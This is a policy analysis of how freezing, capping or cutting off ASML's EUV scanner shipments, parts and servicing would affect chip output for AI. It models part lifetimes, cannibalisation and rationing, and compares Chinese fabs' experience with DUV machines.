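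Better chip designs would help as well. Patel says that Nvidia triples or quadruples performance with each new generation, about every two years. Part of that comes from lower-precision arithmetic, part from using more silicon per product, and part from finer manufacturing processes, so the gain per EUV pass is smaller. It would take a gain of only 28% a year for two years to make up for having 39% fewer scanners. (Designs would have improved without the freeze as well, so this is a comparison with today's computing power per pass and not with what the world would otherwise have had.)

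A freeze would slow some of those improvements. Fouquet says that new scanners are going to 2-nanometre production and will later go to 1.4-nanometre, while upgrades mostly serve older processes. Without new machines, a chipmaker could equip each new process only by taking scanners from existing lines, which would reduce their output.

The number of AI chips in use would also keep rising, because a freeze limits only annual production. At 21 gigawatts a year, three years of production would add more than 60 gigawatts to the chips already in data centres. Owners would also have reason to keep old chips running longer. Patel reports recent multi-year rental deals at up to $2.40 an hour for Nvidia's H100, an older chip that costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. He attributes the high price to scarcity and better AI models.

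### A freeze, a quota or replacements only

A government could stop all deliveries, allow a fixed number each year, or let a fab buy a scanner only when it retires one. The comparison below uses the same 300 machines and the same plan for 495.

| Rule from 2027 | Scanners at the end of 2028 | Below ASML's plan | What it holds constant | What can still rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total freeze | 300, or slightly fewer | 39%, or slightly more | the maximum number of scanners | output per scanner, AI's share |
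| Replacement only | 300 | 39% | the number of scanners | output per scanner (faster than under a freeze), AI's share |
| Quota of 65 a year | 430 | 13% | the number added each year | the fleet, output per scanner, AI's share |

A total freeze on new shipments is the simplest rule to state, but it would hurt ASML the most. EUV systems brought in €3.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion in sales in the second quarter of 2026, so the company would lose about two fifths of its revenue. The number of working EUV machines would fall as they wore out, but only slowly as long as ASML kept maintaining them.

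With a quota of 65 a year, the fleet would grow by 22% in the first year, 18% in the second, and a smaller percentage each year after that. ASML and Zeiss would keep their production lines and specialists, so governments could tighten or loosen the limit without waiting for the companies to rebuild capacity. Governments would also have to decide how to divide the 65 machines among chipmakers that all want more, which is likely to be the most contentious part of running a quota.

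The quota should limit total rated capacity in wafers per hour, and later upgrades should count against it. If it limited the number of machines instead, ASML and its customers would fill it with the fastest model available, so it would allow more output with each new model. Sixty-five NXE:3800Fs, for example, have the same rated capacity as about 106 NXE:3600Ds.

Allowing new scanners only as replacements would still let capacity grow, and it would give fabs a reason to retire working machines early. If chipmakers used all of ASML's planned output for 2027 and 2028 to replace their 195 slowest scanners, and the old ones averaged 150 wafers an hour, the fleet's rated capacity would rise by about a third while the number of scanners stayed at 300. Requiring fabs to retire as much capacity as they buy would prevent this. A fab that wanted one NXE:3800F would have to give up two NXE:3400Cs,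 which are rated at 135 wafers an hour each. It would also have to scrap them or return them to ASML, which already resells used lithography machines and sold 25, of all types, in the first nine months of 2026.

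## What keeps an EUV scanner running

A freeze on new shipments would leave about 300 scanners in fabs. They would keep printing chips only as long as someone replaced worn parts and corrected drift. ASML does most of this work today.

### Tin, laser and collector

The parts with the shortest published lifetimes are all in the light source. Its droplet generator forces molten tin through a fine nozzle, and the newest machines fire 60,000 droplets a second, up from 50,000, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. If the nozzle clogs or the droplets stray, the laser misses them and the light weakens or fails. WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019) reports ASML figures showing that a generator lasted about 100 hours in 2014 and more than 1,000 in 2019. At 1,000 hours each, a scanner running continuously would use eight or nine generators a year. Engineers also had to power down the source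 to refill it with tin before the NXE:3400C, which can be refilled while running.

The collector mirror, 65 centimetres across, reflects less light as tin dirties it. In 2019 it lost about 0.15% of its reflectivity per billion pulses, or 10% in 15 days of continuous firing. Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, a summary of an ASML conference talk, reports that by 2021 a 10% loss took 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days. ASML's engineers have since reported progress towards a trillion pulses.

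A dirty collector slows the scanner long before stopping it, because it reflects less light and each field needs a longer exposure to receive the same dose. At the exposure times worked out earlier for the NXE:3400C, losing 10% of the light cuts wafer output by about 6% at a dose of 30 millijoules and 8% at 60. Eventually the lost output justifies stopping the machine to swap the collector. The swap took up to a week on early scanners and a day or two by 2019. *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* (Cutress, 2019) gives 8 to 10 hours for the NXE:3400C.

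If a fab swapped the collector each time it lost 10% of its reflectivity, it would have needed about 24 swaps in 2019, at just over a day each, which is 7% of the machine's time. With the 2021 lifetime and the faster swap, it would need eight a year, taking less than 1% of the time. Both figures are upper limits, since the source does not fire all the time. Still, longer-lived collectors and quicker swaps probably explain a good part of the rise in availability since 2019.

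The source chamber holds hydrogen at low pressure, which slows the flying tin and combines with it to form a gas that pumps can carry away. This keeps the collector clean for much longer. If the pumps or the gas supply falter, the collector fouls faster, and any air that leaks in absorbs EUV light. The pumps and gas lines are the parts of a scanner most like ordinary fab equipment, and a chipmaker's own staff could probably maintain them.

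The drive laser, which turns the droplets into plasma, takes up much space outside the scanner. *Light sources for EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, 2017) shows a seed laser feeding a chain of amplifiers on the floor below the fab, and a beam line carrying the pulses up to the source. If an amplifier weakens, each droplet receives less energy and the scanner gets less light. TRUMPF, the German company that makes the laser, stocks spare parts and service tools and can deliver from a warehouse near ASML every day of the year. Its electronics service concentrates on repairing units, whereas the usual practice is to send a mechanic to the customer.

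### Mirrors, stages, sensors and pellicles

The projection mirrors are well away from the tin, but the light heats them and their shape drifts slightly. On recent models, a sensor in the wafer stage measures the resulting distortions, and small actuators adjust the mirrors to compensate, as Maas and colleagues describe. Fabs do not replace these mirrors on a schedule as they do collectors. If one failed, the fab would need Zeiss to make a new one and help fit it.

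During a Covid lockdown, a scanner in Japan needed a new lens element. It must have been a DUV machine, since EUV scanners have no lenses. ASML could not send its engineers and expected the machine to be down for six to nine months. A Zeiss specialist then trained local engineers by video and talked them through the replacement, ASML's Wayne Allan told Link Magazine, a Dutch trade publication. A ban on service would therefore have to cover advice given by video as well as visits. The incident also suggests that even competent engineers could not have replaced the element without the specialist's help.

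The stages that carry the wafer and the mask must accelerate hard and stop in the right place tens of millions of times a year. In 2023 Maas and colleagues reported more than 50 million test cycles without problems on the NXE:3800E's top module, which carries the mask. At 96 fields per wafer and Patel's 590,000 passes a year, a scanner makes about 57 million sweeps a year. If one test cycle is one sweep, the test covered somewhat less than a year of production, which is too short to show how long a stage lasts.

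A scanner with a drifting stage or sensor may keep printing, but the layers no longer line up and more of the chips fail. ASML's limits for the misalignment between layers printed on two different scanners are 1.5 nanometres for the NXE:3400C and 0.9 for the NXE:3800E (Maas et al.). Engineers have to keep recalibrating the machines to stay within those limits, and they rely on ASML's measuring equipment and control software to do it. According to ASML's 2025 annual report, the ever-smaller features of advanced chips would be impossible to print without that software. Availability figures would not show this decline, which may matter as much as breakdowns do.

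Pellicles are the exception to ASML's control over parts. A pellicle is a very thin film that keeps stray particles off the mask. In 2019 about one particle landed on a mask for every 10,000 exposures, and some chipmakers did without pellicles because the film absorbs light. The film of that time let through 83% of the light on each pass, and the light crosses it twice, on its way to and from the mask, so about 69% remained. Maas and colleagues show third parties supplying the later films, with a plan to raise transmission from 90% to more than 94% and make films that withstand light sources of over 600 watts. A fab cut off by ASML could keep buying these films unless a government restricted their makers too.

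The table summarizes this, with lifetimes where ASML has given them. The last column is a judgement based on how often each job comes up and how much special knowledge it seems to need.

| Part | Sign of decline | Lifetime | Maker | Who could probably fit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droplet generator | unstable droplets, weak light | over 1,000 hours (2019) | ASML, San Diego | ASML, or a trained customer crew |
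| Collector | steady loss of light | 10% lost in 46 days of firing (2021) | Zeiss | ASML, or a trained customer crew |
| Drive laser | weaker or uneven pulses | – | TRUMPF | ASML with TRUMPF |
| Vacuum and hydrogen | leaks, faster fouling | – | various suppliers | ASML or the fab |
| Projection mirrors | distorted image | – | Zeiss | ASML with Zeiss |
| Stages and sensors | misaligned layers | – | ASML and its suppliers | ASML specialists |
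| Pellicle | tears, absorbed light | – | third parties | the fab |

### ASML's service organisation

ASML has about 10,000 customer support staff, nearly a quarter of its workforce, who look after both DUV and EUV machines. *Component Redesigns and the Impact of Their Implementation Policy* (Neefs, Lamghari-Idrissi and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of ASML systems in the field at 4,500 in 2016. That would be about two support staff per machine, and an EUV scanner must need more than the average.

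Revenue is a less useful measure of servicing work because ASML reports service and upgrades together. The two brought in €2.76 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 30% of ASML's sales.

ASML's profile of Edison Alameda, who supports EUV machines in Chandler, Arizona, describes how a repair proceeds. Alameda starts at seven in the morning with the night shift's report on problems from the past 12 hours. First-line engineers work on the machine itself. Alameda, a second-line engineer, studies the machine's data remotely, plans the repair, and asks the customer for more time on the machine when the data justify it. If this doesn't fix the problem, specialists in particular modules step in. Alameda's speciality is positioning, which covers the stages. Further help comes from a regional network and from engineers in Taiwan, South Korea and Europe, who share what they have learned.

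ASML's local teams solve about 95% of problems, according to Alameda. This does not mean that customers could solve 95% themselves. The figure also counts problems rather than hours of downtime, and the remaining 5% presumably includes many of the longest stoppages. Still, it suggests that most of the skill needed day to day is already near the fabs, where a chipmaker under embargo might try to hire the people who have it.

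ASML uses data from the more than 100,000 sensors and actuators in each lithography system to predict and diagnose failures. (The same data could help a regulator check how much a fab prints.) AI tools search the company's repair records and suggest causes, but ASML says newer and more complex systems such as EUV still depend heavily on human expertise. That dependence may lessen during a long embargo, although a chipmaker would still need ASML's repair records.

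### Spare parts and very long stoppages

ASML stores parts close to its customers and meets more than 99% of requests within 24 hours. A ban on exporting parts from the Netherlands would therefore affect the fabs only after they had used up the stock already abroad, unless the ban covered that stock too.

Even if 99% of individual items arrive on time, the share of repairs finished on time can be lower, because some repairs need several parts, along with special tools for handling and aligning them, and cannot finish until the last item arrives. If a repair needs ten items, and each independently has a 99% chance of arriving within a day, nearly one such repair in ten has to wait longer.

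Long waits are expensive. Neefs and colleagues cite a 2014 figure of €72,000 as the average cost of each hour a lithography system is down. They also cite a recovery time of up to 27 days for a chipmaker after 24 hours of downtime. Recovery is slow because fabs plan their production around these machines and leave them little spare capacity. To make up 24 hours of lost work in 27 days, a machine has to run about 4% above its normal load, so a fab that takes that long has only about 4% spare capacity.

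ASML and Eindhoven University of Technology worked on the problem together. *Increasing Chip Availability Through a New After-Sales Service Supply Concept at ASML* (2022) describes how, from 2017, ASML reviewed its service because customers had become more concerned about rare but very long stoppages. ASML changed how it measured its service and how it planned stocks of parts and tools. After pilots, it introduced the new approach worldwide in 2020. The number of extremely long stoppages fell by 20%, and the paper estimates the benefit to the chip industry at €1.5 billion a year.

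The estimate is partly ASML's assessment of itself, and it covers all of the company's machines. But it is not wildly large. At €72,000 an hour, €1.5 billion is about 21,000 hours, or less than five hours a year for each of 4,500 machines. A small change in total downtime can evidently be worth a lot when it prevents the worst stoppages. More relevant to an embargo, ASML achieved the reduction by changing how it measured and planned its service. A chipmaker with its own store of parts would have to do the same planning for a much smaller fleet, where it is harder to predict which part will fail next. Even ASML's planning can still improve. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Master's student manages to make ASML spare parts supply chain 5 percent* describes a student's AI model that could save the company millions of euros a year.

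Repair is as important as a stock of spare parts. In the system that Neefs and colleagues model, an engineer replaces a failed part with one from the local store and sends the broken one to a repair centre. If the centre can fix it, the part returns to stock as good as new. In 2025 ASML reused 90% of the parts that came back from the field and its factories. If nine out of ten failed parts return to service, a fab that lost the repair centre would use up new parts ten times as fast. The 90% covers all ASML products, and the rate for EUV parts could be quite different. Even so, an embargo that stopped new parts but let ASML go on repairing old ones would leave most of the supply intact.

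ASML is also moving some repair work and some purchasing of service parts closer to customers. This speeds up service and would make a cut-off harder to enforce from the Netherlands alone.

### Availability from 2019 to 2026

ASML has improved availability a great deal, but its figures measure different things and do not form a clean series.

| Date | Machines | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Before volume production | light sources at chipmakers | up to 70% |
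| July 2019 | Low-NA | about 70% for the worst fifth, nearly 85% for the best |
| December 2019 | Low-NA, 13-week average | about 75% |
| Mid-2021 | Low-NA | 75% to 95% |
| Earlier in 2026 | High-NA | 80% |
| July 2026 | High-NA | 84% |
| Late 2026 (target) | High-NA | 90% |

The earliest availability figure comes from Farrar, who wrote when chipmakers had only five of these light sources and used them to develop processes. Availability had reached even that level mainly because collectors were lasting longer.

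In December 2019, EUV machines were available about 75% of the time, and updates accounted for about 10 of the 25 percentage points of downtime. Customers who postponed the updates got about 85% availability. A fab that lost ASML's support would also stop getting updates, so its availability might even rise slightly at first.

For Low-NA scanners today, Patel's assumption of 90% is reasonable. It is within the 2021 range and below the 95% that ASML was aiming for in 2019, which DUV machines had already reached. Going from 75% to 90% gives a fab 20% more running time from the same scanner and cuts the time lost from 91 days a year to about 37.

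High-NA shows how much keeping a scanner running depends on accumulated experience. Bits&Chips' *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase* describes machines that could be down for long periods after the customer had accepted them, which ruled out testing for production. ASML has since been applying what it learned from diagnosing and maintaining Low-NA scanners, and its longer-term goal for High-NA is 93% availability. ASML learns from every EUV scanner in the world, whereas a chipmaker without ASML's help would learn only from the ones it owned. TSMC, with perhaps 150, might still learn quickly, but Micron would find it much harder.

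### What chipmakers already do themselves

Neefs and colleagues write that many chipmakers prefer to leave the maintenance of lithography machines to ASML because downtime costs them so much. The chipmakers still control the schedule. An equipment manufacturer typically cannot make a customer replace a part before it fails, and Alameda has to ask for time on the machine.

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML offers certain customers, such as TSMC, joint service contracts, under which they do part of the routine maintenance and have access to their own machines' systems (carried in the Bangkok Post as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*). The story does not list the maintenance tasks. They plausibly include refilling tin and swapping droplet generators or collectors, since these jobs come up every few weeks, but this is a guess.

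Much less is known about Samsung and Intel. ASML does not name the customer that Alameda supports. Intel's large Arizona fabs are in Chandler, so ASML's engineers may well do both the first-line and the second-line work on Intel's scanners. Even then, Intel might do routine jobs itself. There is even less evidence about Samsung, and it would be rash to assume that it can do everything TSMC can.

All three may have more skill than they use. ASML's training centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan teach customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain its machines, and its customer website offers manuals, courses and software tools. A chipmaker that saw an embargo coming could send more people on the courses and download what it was entitled to. This would not give it the parts, and the courses probably don't cover the problems that ASML's own local teams have to pass on to others.

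The division of work also matters for how a government words a restriction. A ban on ASML's visits alone would let TSMC continue the routine jobs for as long as parts arrived. If the government stopped only the parts, ASML's engineers could still help each fab make the most of its stock and move parts between machines.

### Disabling a scanner remotely

The same Bloomberg story is the main source for the claim that ASML can switch off EUV scanners remotely. According to unnamed people cited in the story, American officials had privately raised the danger of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and when the Dutch government asked ASML about it, the company reassured officials that it could do this to TSMC's machines. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

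Other outlets add little independent evidence. The South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* republishes Bloomberg's story. The technology news site TNW (2024) also relies on Bloomberg, and says ASML could carry out the shutdown through the software updates that maintenance requires. It also speculates that the machines' millions of lines of code may well include a kill switch. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable". That would be true if ASML disabled the machines, but also if the fab merely lost its foreign suppliers.

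ASML can probably disable its scanners remotely in some form, since it writes the software that runs them. It is much less clear whether this would work against an unwilling owner. TSMC would presumably want its scanners disabled in an invasion of Taiwan and would help, but chipmakers under a worldwide limit would want theirs to keep running. If the command has to arrive over a network or in an update, a fab could disconnect the machine or refuse the update. Bloomberg's sources did not say whether a scanner can run for long without a connection to ASML, and a government would need to know that before it relied on remote disabling.

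Disabling scanners would cut capacity immediately, and ASML could choose which ones to turn off. Switching off 30 out of 300 similar machines would cut capacity by 10%, and ASML might be able to restore them later. Withdrawing parts and service requires no access to the machines, so the owner has no way to block it. But capacity would fall gradually, and the owner would decide which machines to run and which to strip for parts. A scanner that had gone without proper maintenance for a year or two might also be hard to bring back into service if governments lifted the limit.

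Bloomberg's sources said that EUV scanners quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. The droplet generator and the collector wear out fast enough to make that believable for a fab with no spares, which would be in trouble within a couple of months. But fabs have spare parts nearby, and some have staff who can install them.

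## How long fabs could run without ASML's service and parts

There are no reports of a fab with working EUV scanners losing ASML's support, so estimates of how long one could keep running are inferred mostly from older DUV machines and the little ASML has published about part lifetimes.

One EUV machine may already be without ASML's service. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected a machine had reached China, which ASML denied. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) said in late July that no evidence had become public. It argues that having a machine does not give its owner the maintenance skill to run it at competitive performance. That seems right for a laboratory with no EUV experience, but less so for TSMC, which has run these machines for years.

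A fire at an ASML plant in January 2022 provides a little evidence about short interruptions. It damaged part of the area where ASML makes wafer clamps for EUV scanners, and the company had to work out how to protect both field service and deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fire at ASML Could Disrupt EUV Fab Tool Supply*. The world's EUV machines still exposed about 52 million wafers that year, so any shortage of clamps must have been small or brief.

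### Predictions, mostly about DUV

The published estimates for EUV are vague. Bloomberg's sources said that the machines quickly stop without ASML's parts, but gave no number. Andrew Buss, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told The Register in the same month that ASML's machines would not run for long without constant attention, but he gave no number either.

Estimates for DUV are more definite. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* said in 2024 that advanced DUV machines in Chinese fabs might be inoperable in 2025 if the Dutch government banned their servicing. The government did not impose the ban, so the prediction remains untested. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicts that a cut-off would significantly degrade China's DUV fleet within a year. It relies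 on one unnamed expert, who said the machines need maintenance by ASML about every six months. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) gives the same interval but cites CNAS for it, so it is not independent evidence.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a newsletter article from mid-2026, reports that some experts expect Chinese fabs' foreign tools to be inoperable within a year, though its author doubts this. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) endorses a bill that would end the servicing. It claims, without giving a calculation, that ending the servicing could make Huawei's DUV fleet obsolete within a few years.

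王 (2026), in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, quotes ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, as guaranteeing that if ASML left its Chinese customers' fabs, somebody else would immediately service the machines under another brand. Fouquet added that this had already happened with other toolmakers' equipment, and that the fabs had kept running.

| Date | Who | Machines | What ASML would withdraw | Prediction |
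|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bloomberg's sources, in the Bangkok Post | EUV | parts | they quickly stop |
| May 2024 | Buss, in The Register | ASML's advanced machines, in a story about EUV | regular upkeep | they do not run for long |
| 2024 | Tom's Hardware | DUV | service | possibly inoperable the next year |
| December 2025 | CNAS | DUV | engineers' maintenance | significantly degraded in a year |
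| April 2026 | FDD Action | DUV | service | obsolete within a few years |
| Mid-2026 | experts cited by ChinaTalk | DUV and other tools | engineers and parts | inoperable within a year |
| November 2026 | Fouquet, quoted by 王 | DUV | engineers | they keep running |

Several of the people predicting a quick decline want the servicing to end, while Fouquet's company, ASML, earns a great deal from it. None of the estimates is based on published failure rates, so it is useful to work out what different rates would imply.

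### A model of a fleet without parts

Suppose N scanners each need a certain part λ times a year, and fabs hold S spares. The spares last

T = S / (λN)

years. With 300 scanners, 50 spares and a λ of 0.5, the fabs use 150 parts a year and run out after four months.

What happens next depends on whether they practise cannibalisation, which means taking parts from some machines to keep others running. Without it, a scanner stops for good the first time any critical part fails. The number still running t years after the spares run out is

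n(t) = N · e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)t)

If each machine has four critical parts that each fail 0.5 times a year, the combined failure rate is 2 a year per machine. The number of machines still running then halves about every four months.

With full cannibalisation, a scanner that has lost one part gives up its other three as spares. One stripped machine can cover one failure of each kind, so the fleet shrinks only as fast as the fabs use up the scarcest part:

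n(t) = N · e^(−λₘₐₓt)

Here λₘₐₓ is the failure rate of that part. At 0.5 a year, the fleet halves about every 17 months. The table assumes 50 spares of each of the four parts, so every machine in both fleets keeps running for the first four months.

| Time since the cut-off | Running, with full sharing | Running, with no sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 276 | 215 |
| 1 year | 215 | 79 |
| 2 years | 130 | 11 |
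| 3 years | 79 | 1 |

Real fabs would do worse than they would with full sharing of parts, because the scanners belong to competing companies and parts from one model may not fit another. An unusual number of failures of one part also hurts a small fleet more than a large one. Moving a part can cause damage too. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times warns against removing a DUV scanner's wafer stage without factory calibration.

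Fabs could also keep their scanners running longer by repairing parts. If they could repair half of the parts that failed, the 50 spares would last eight months, and the fleet would then halve every 33 months. They could also strip their slowest machines for parts first, so that capacity would fall more slowly than the number of scanners.

The assumed rate of 0.5 is far too low for at least one part, the droplet generator. At its 2019 lifetime of about 1,000 hours, each scanner uses about eight a year. At that rate, 300 scanners would use about 2,400 a year, and fifty spares would last about a week. Generators wear out at a fairly predictable age, so those already installed would all be finished about six weeks later. Sharing them between scanners could only keep fewer machines running for longer.

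On those figures, the world's EUV fleet would stop in about two months. ASML has probably made the generators last longer since 2019, but even if each lasted 3,000 hours, the fleet would need nearly 800 a year. The most important unknown in the estimate seems to be whether a chipmaker could refurbish a worn generator, for instance by cleaning or replacing its nozzle. There is no public evidence either way. If refurbishment were possible, some other part would limit how long the fab could run, perhaps one that fails every year or two. Otherwise, the fab would stop when its stock of generators ran out, even if it could fix everything else.

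TRUMPF says the drive laser is available more than 99% of the time, so it loses less than 88 hours a year. If each stoppage lasted a day, that would be fewer than four a year. But the figure is for lasers that TRUMPF supports, and it doesn't show how many stoppages require a new part.

### Slower scanners and worse chips

In the model, a scanner is either running or stopped. In practice, many would keep running but perform worse, which is harder for an outsider to see than a shutdown.

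A fab that could not get new collectors could keep using the old ones and accept less light. At the 2021 rate, a collector loses 10% of its reflectivity in 46 days of firing. If it kept losing 10% of what remained every 46 days, it would lose 57% in a year of continuous firing. At a dose of 60 millijoules, and with the exposure times worked out earlier for the NXE:3400C, that would halve the scanner's output. If ASML has reached its aim of a trillion pulses for each 10% loss of reflectivity, the collector would lose only about 15% of its reflectivity in a year, and the scanner would lose about 12% of its output. The source does not fire all the time, so the losses over a year would be smaller in both cases.

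Scanners would also gradually lose alignment, because they drift without regular recalibration. EUV fabs need fewer exposures per layer than fabs that make similar chips with DUV, so they have fewer chances of misalignment, but the permitted error is also smaller. A fab could move its worst scanners to less demanding layers, which would help until it ran out of such layers.

These losses multiply. With full sharing, the fleet has 72% of its scanners after a year. If each scanner prints 12% fewer wafers and each wafer yields 10% fewer good chips (the 10% is a guess), output falls to 57% of what it was.

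AI chip output need not fall as much, because fabs could shift capacity from other products, as they could under a freeze. If AI chips used 25% of EUV capacity before the cut-off, fabs could maintain their full output by giving them 44% of the remaining capacity. On these assumptions, a complete cut-off might not reduce AI chip output below its starting level in the first year, but it would prevent the growth that would otherwise have come from better use of the machines.

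### Fabs that lost their American engineers

Chinese fabs have twice lost the engineers of American toolmakers, and the outcomes were very different.

Fujian Jinhua was a new memory maker preparing to start production when the US government barred American companies from supplying it in October 2018. Those companies' engineers left, and Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, suspended its own work. Jinhua did not reach the volume production it had planned for 2019. Because it had no commercial output before the ban, the case shows how vulnerable a fab is while it is still installing and tuning its equipment. A chipmaker building a new EUV fab would be in a similar position, because only ASML knows how to set up the scanners.

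American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, and other advanced Chinese fabs after new American rules took effect in October 2022. YMTC was already producing in volume. It kept producing and has since introduced denser generations of its memory. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, also kept producing. It had sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022, and in 2023 Huawei released a phone whose chips were made with older ASML machines and tools from two American suppliers, the Bangkok Post reported.

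Fouquet may have had these companies in mind when he described fabs that kept running without their toolmakers. Their experience is good evidence that a working fab can survive the loss of some suppliers. But the American suppliers mainly provided machines for etching, depositing and inspecting films. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, but finds no comparable Chinese substitute in lithography. In addition, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron were still allowed to service their machines in the same fabs.

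Chinese output since 2022 does not show that DUV scanners can run without ASML, because ASML continued to service them. ASML's Roger Dassen confirmed in July 2024 that the company had staff inside Chinese customers' fabs, according to TrendForce, and the debate in November 2026 was still about whether to withdraw those staff.

China is gaining skill in working on older DUV machines without ASML. Export rules let ASML do basic maintenance there but not major upgrades, so fabs have turned to others. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which relies on the Financial Times, describes fabs buying wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems on secondary markets, including some parts from machines dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, install and calibrate them.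 People who can install and align a better stage can presumably replace a broken one.

芯智讯's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), a Chinese trade article, gives a more cautious assessment of what the fabs can do themselves. It says they can do some routine maintenance but still depend heavily on ASML to calibrate core modules, trace difficult faults, and repair or replace components. It predicts that in-house teams, stocks of parts and outside firms could keep some of the machines running after a cut-off, but with increasing difficulty.

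### Would Huawei's scanners be obsolete in a few years?

FDD Action's claim is about DUV machines that make chips for Huawei, mostly at SMIC. Judging it requires knowing how many scanners China has and how many Huawei needs.

芯智讯 cites an estimate that Chinese fabs had imported about 343 ASML immersion scanners by early 2026. Some of these may no longer work. About 270 of the imports were a single model, the NXT:1980i. Such a uniform fleet is close to ideal for cannibalisation, because most of the machines could supply parts for most of the others.

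Huawei could meet its present needs with a small fraction of these immersion scanners. According to the American Enterprise Institute, Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies. If each wafer holds 60 dies and only 20% of them work, which is the low yield that the institute reports for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers. The institute gives a theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year for each scanner. Even if scanners managed only 40% of that and each wafer needed 100 immersion exposures, about 14 scanners would be enough.

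With full sharing, no spares and the same assumed λ of 0.5, a fleet of 343 scanners would take more than six years to shrink to 14. But Huawei wants to expand, and if the number of scanners it needed doubled every year from 14, the whole fleet would be too small after about two years and eight months.

The claim is believable if it means that ending service would stop Huawei's growth within a few years, but much less believable if it means that existing production would end. Poor alignment could end production sooner, since SMIC prints its finest layers in several exposures that must line up, and the 14 scanners would have to be among the best in the country. But the Chinese government could direct other fabs to give up parts, and they have had years to stockpile them.

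### What carries over to TSMC and Samsung

The supply of skilled people is the part of China's experience that applies best elsewhere. ChinaTalk points out that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's field engineers in China are mostly Chinese, hired locally or through subcontractors. If the companies left, the fabs could hire the same people at higher pay. Chipmakers elsewhere could do the same with ASML's local teams, which already solve most problems. A worldwide limit that withdrew ASML's engineers would have to stop chipmakers from hiring them, which probably only their own governments could do.

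TSMC has further advantages over any Chinese fab. It already does some routine EUV maintenance, and it has enough scanners to share parts among them on a large scale without needing a competitor's agreement. Samsung, with perhaps a third as many scanners, could do less of this. SK Hynix has about 20, so two failures could disable a tenth of its fleet.

Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's Cymer both make lasers for DUV scanners, and ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing RSLaser might replace them in China. Nikon also understands immersion scanners because it builds its own. Nobody outside ASML and its suppliers makes the tin source of an EUV machine. Analysts cited in The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* expect China to make immersion DUV machines in volume within two to five years but no viable EUV machine within ten. A Chinese supplier of EUV parts therefore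 seems unlikely to appear soon.

EUV machines also have hardly any second-hand market. ASML typically refurbishes around 30 lithography machines a year, and Powers (2023), in *Revitalization through refurbishment*, wrote that all of them up to then had been DUV. Chinese fabs have bought parts from machines dismantled in countries that ASML still supplied. Under a worldwide limit, though, every owner would be short of parts at once, and the only machines available to dismantle would be ones that somebody wanted to run.

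TSMC and Samsung would still try very hard to keep their machines running, because downtime is already expensive and would cost them more as chips became scarce. An outside firm that learned to rebuild droplet generators could charge very high prices for them.

If chipmakers could not refurbish the short-lived parts, the EUV fleet would probably be in serious trouble within a few months, depending on stocks of spares. If they could, TSMC might keep about half its capacity for two years, with slower machines and lower yields, while smaller owners would drop out sooner. A range this wide makes it hard to design a policy. It also suggests that the one-year predictions for Chinese DUV machines are a poor guide to EUV, since DUV scanners have no tin source to wear out and predictions about SMIC may not apply to TSMC.

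### Warning, hoarding and rationed parts

Chinese fabs have had ample warning that they could lose ASML's servicing. Fortune (2024) reported in April of that year that Washington was pressing the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines they had sold to China. Later that year Data Center Dynamics reported a plan to let ASML's licences for such work lapse at the end of December. ASML was still servicing the machines more than two years after the Fortune report.

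According to the American Enterprise Institute, Chinese companies stockpiled equipment in the two years between the American controls of 2022 and the wider Dutch controls of September 2024. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts their purchases of DUV machines at more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026. Some of these purchases were for expansion rather than stockpiling, but any extra machine can also supply spare parts.

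EUV owners have more to gain from hoarding parts than from hoarding scanners, because ASML cannot build scanners any faster. In the model, normal use is λN parts a year, so a chipmaker that ordered at twice that rate would add a year's supply of spares each year, if ASML could fill the orders. A government could prevent most hoarding of parts by limiting orders to past consumption before announcing any other measure, or by having ASML supply new parts only in exchange for broken ones. The second rule would fit ASML's normal practice quite well, since ASML already repairs and reuses most returned parts.

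Governments could also ration parts permanently instead of cutting them off. If ASML supplies R of the scarcest part each year, and fabs share what they have, the fleet settles at

n = R / λ

If λ is 0.5 and R is 75 a year, 150 scanners could be kept running. A fleet of 300 would shrink gradually towards that number, reaching 225 after about 17 months. Governments could stop the decline simply by raising R, whereas a fleet that had gone two years without proper maintenance might never fully recover.

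Rationing would also become less effective as fabs learned to repair parts. If they could repair half of their failed parts, they could keep all 300 scanners running on the same 75. The regulator would have to track how many machines were running and lower the ration as fabs improved, and each cut would give fabs more reason to become independent of ASML.

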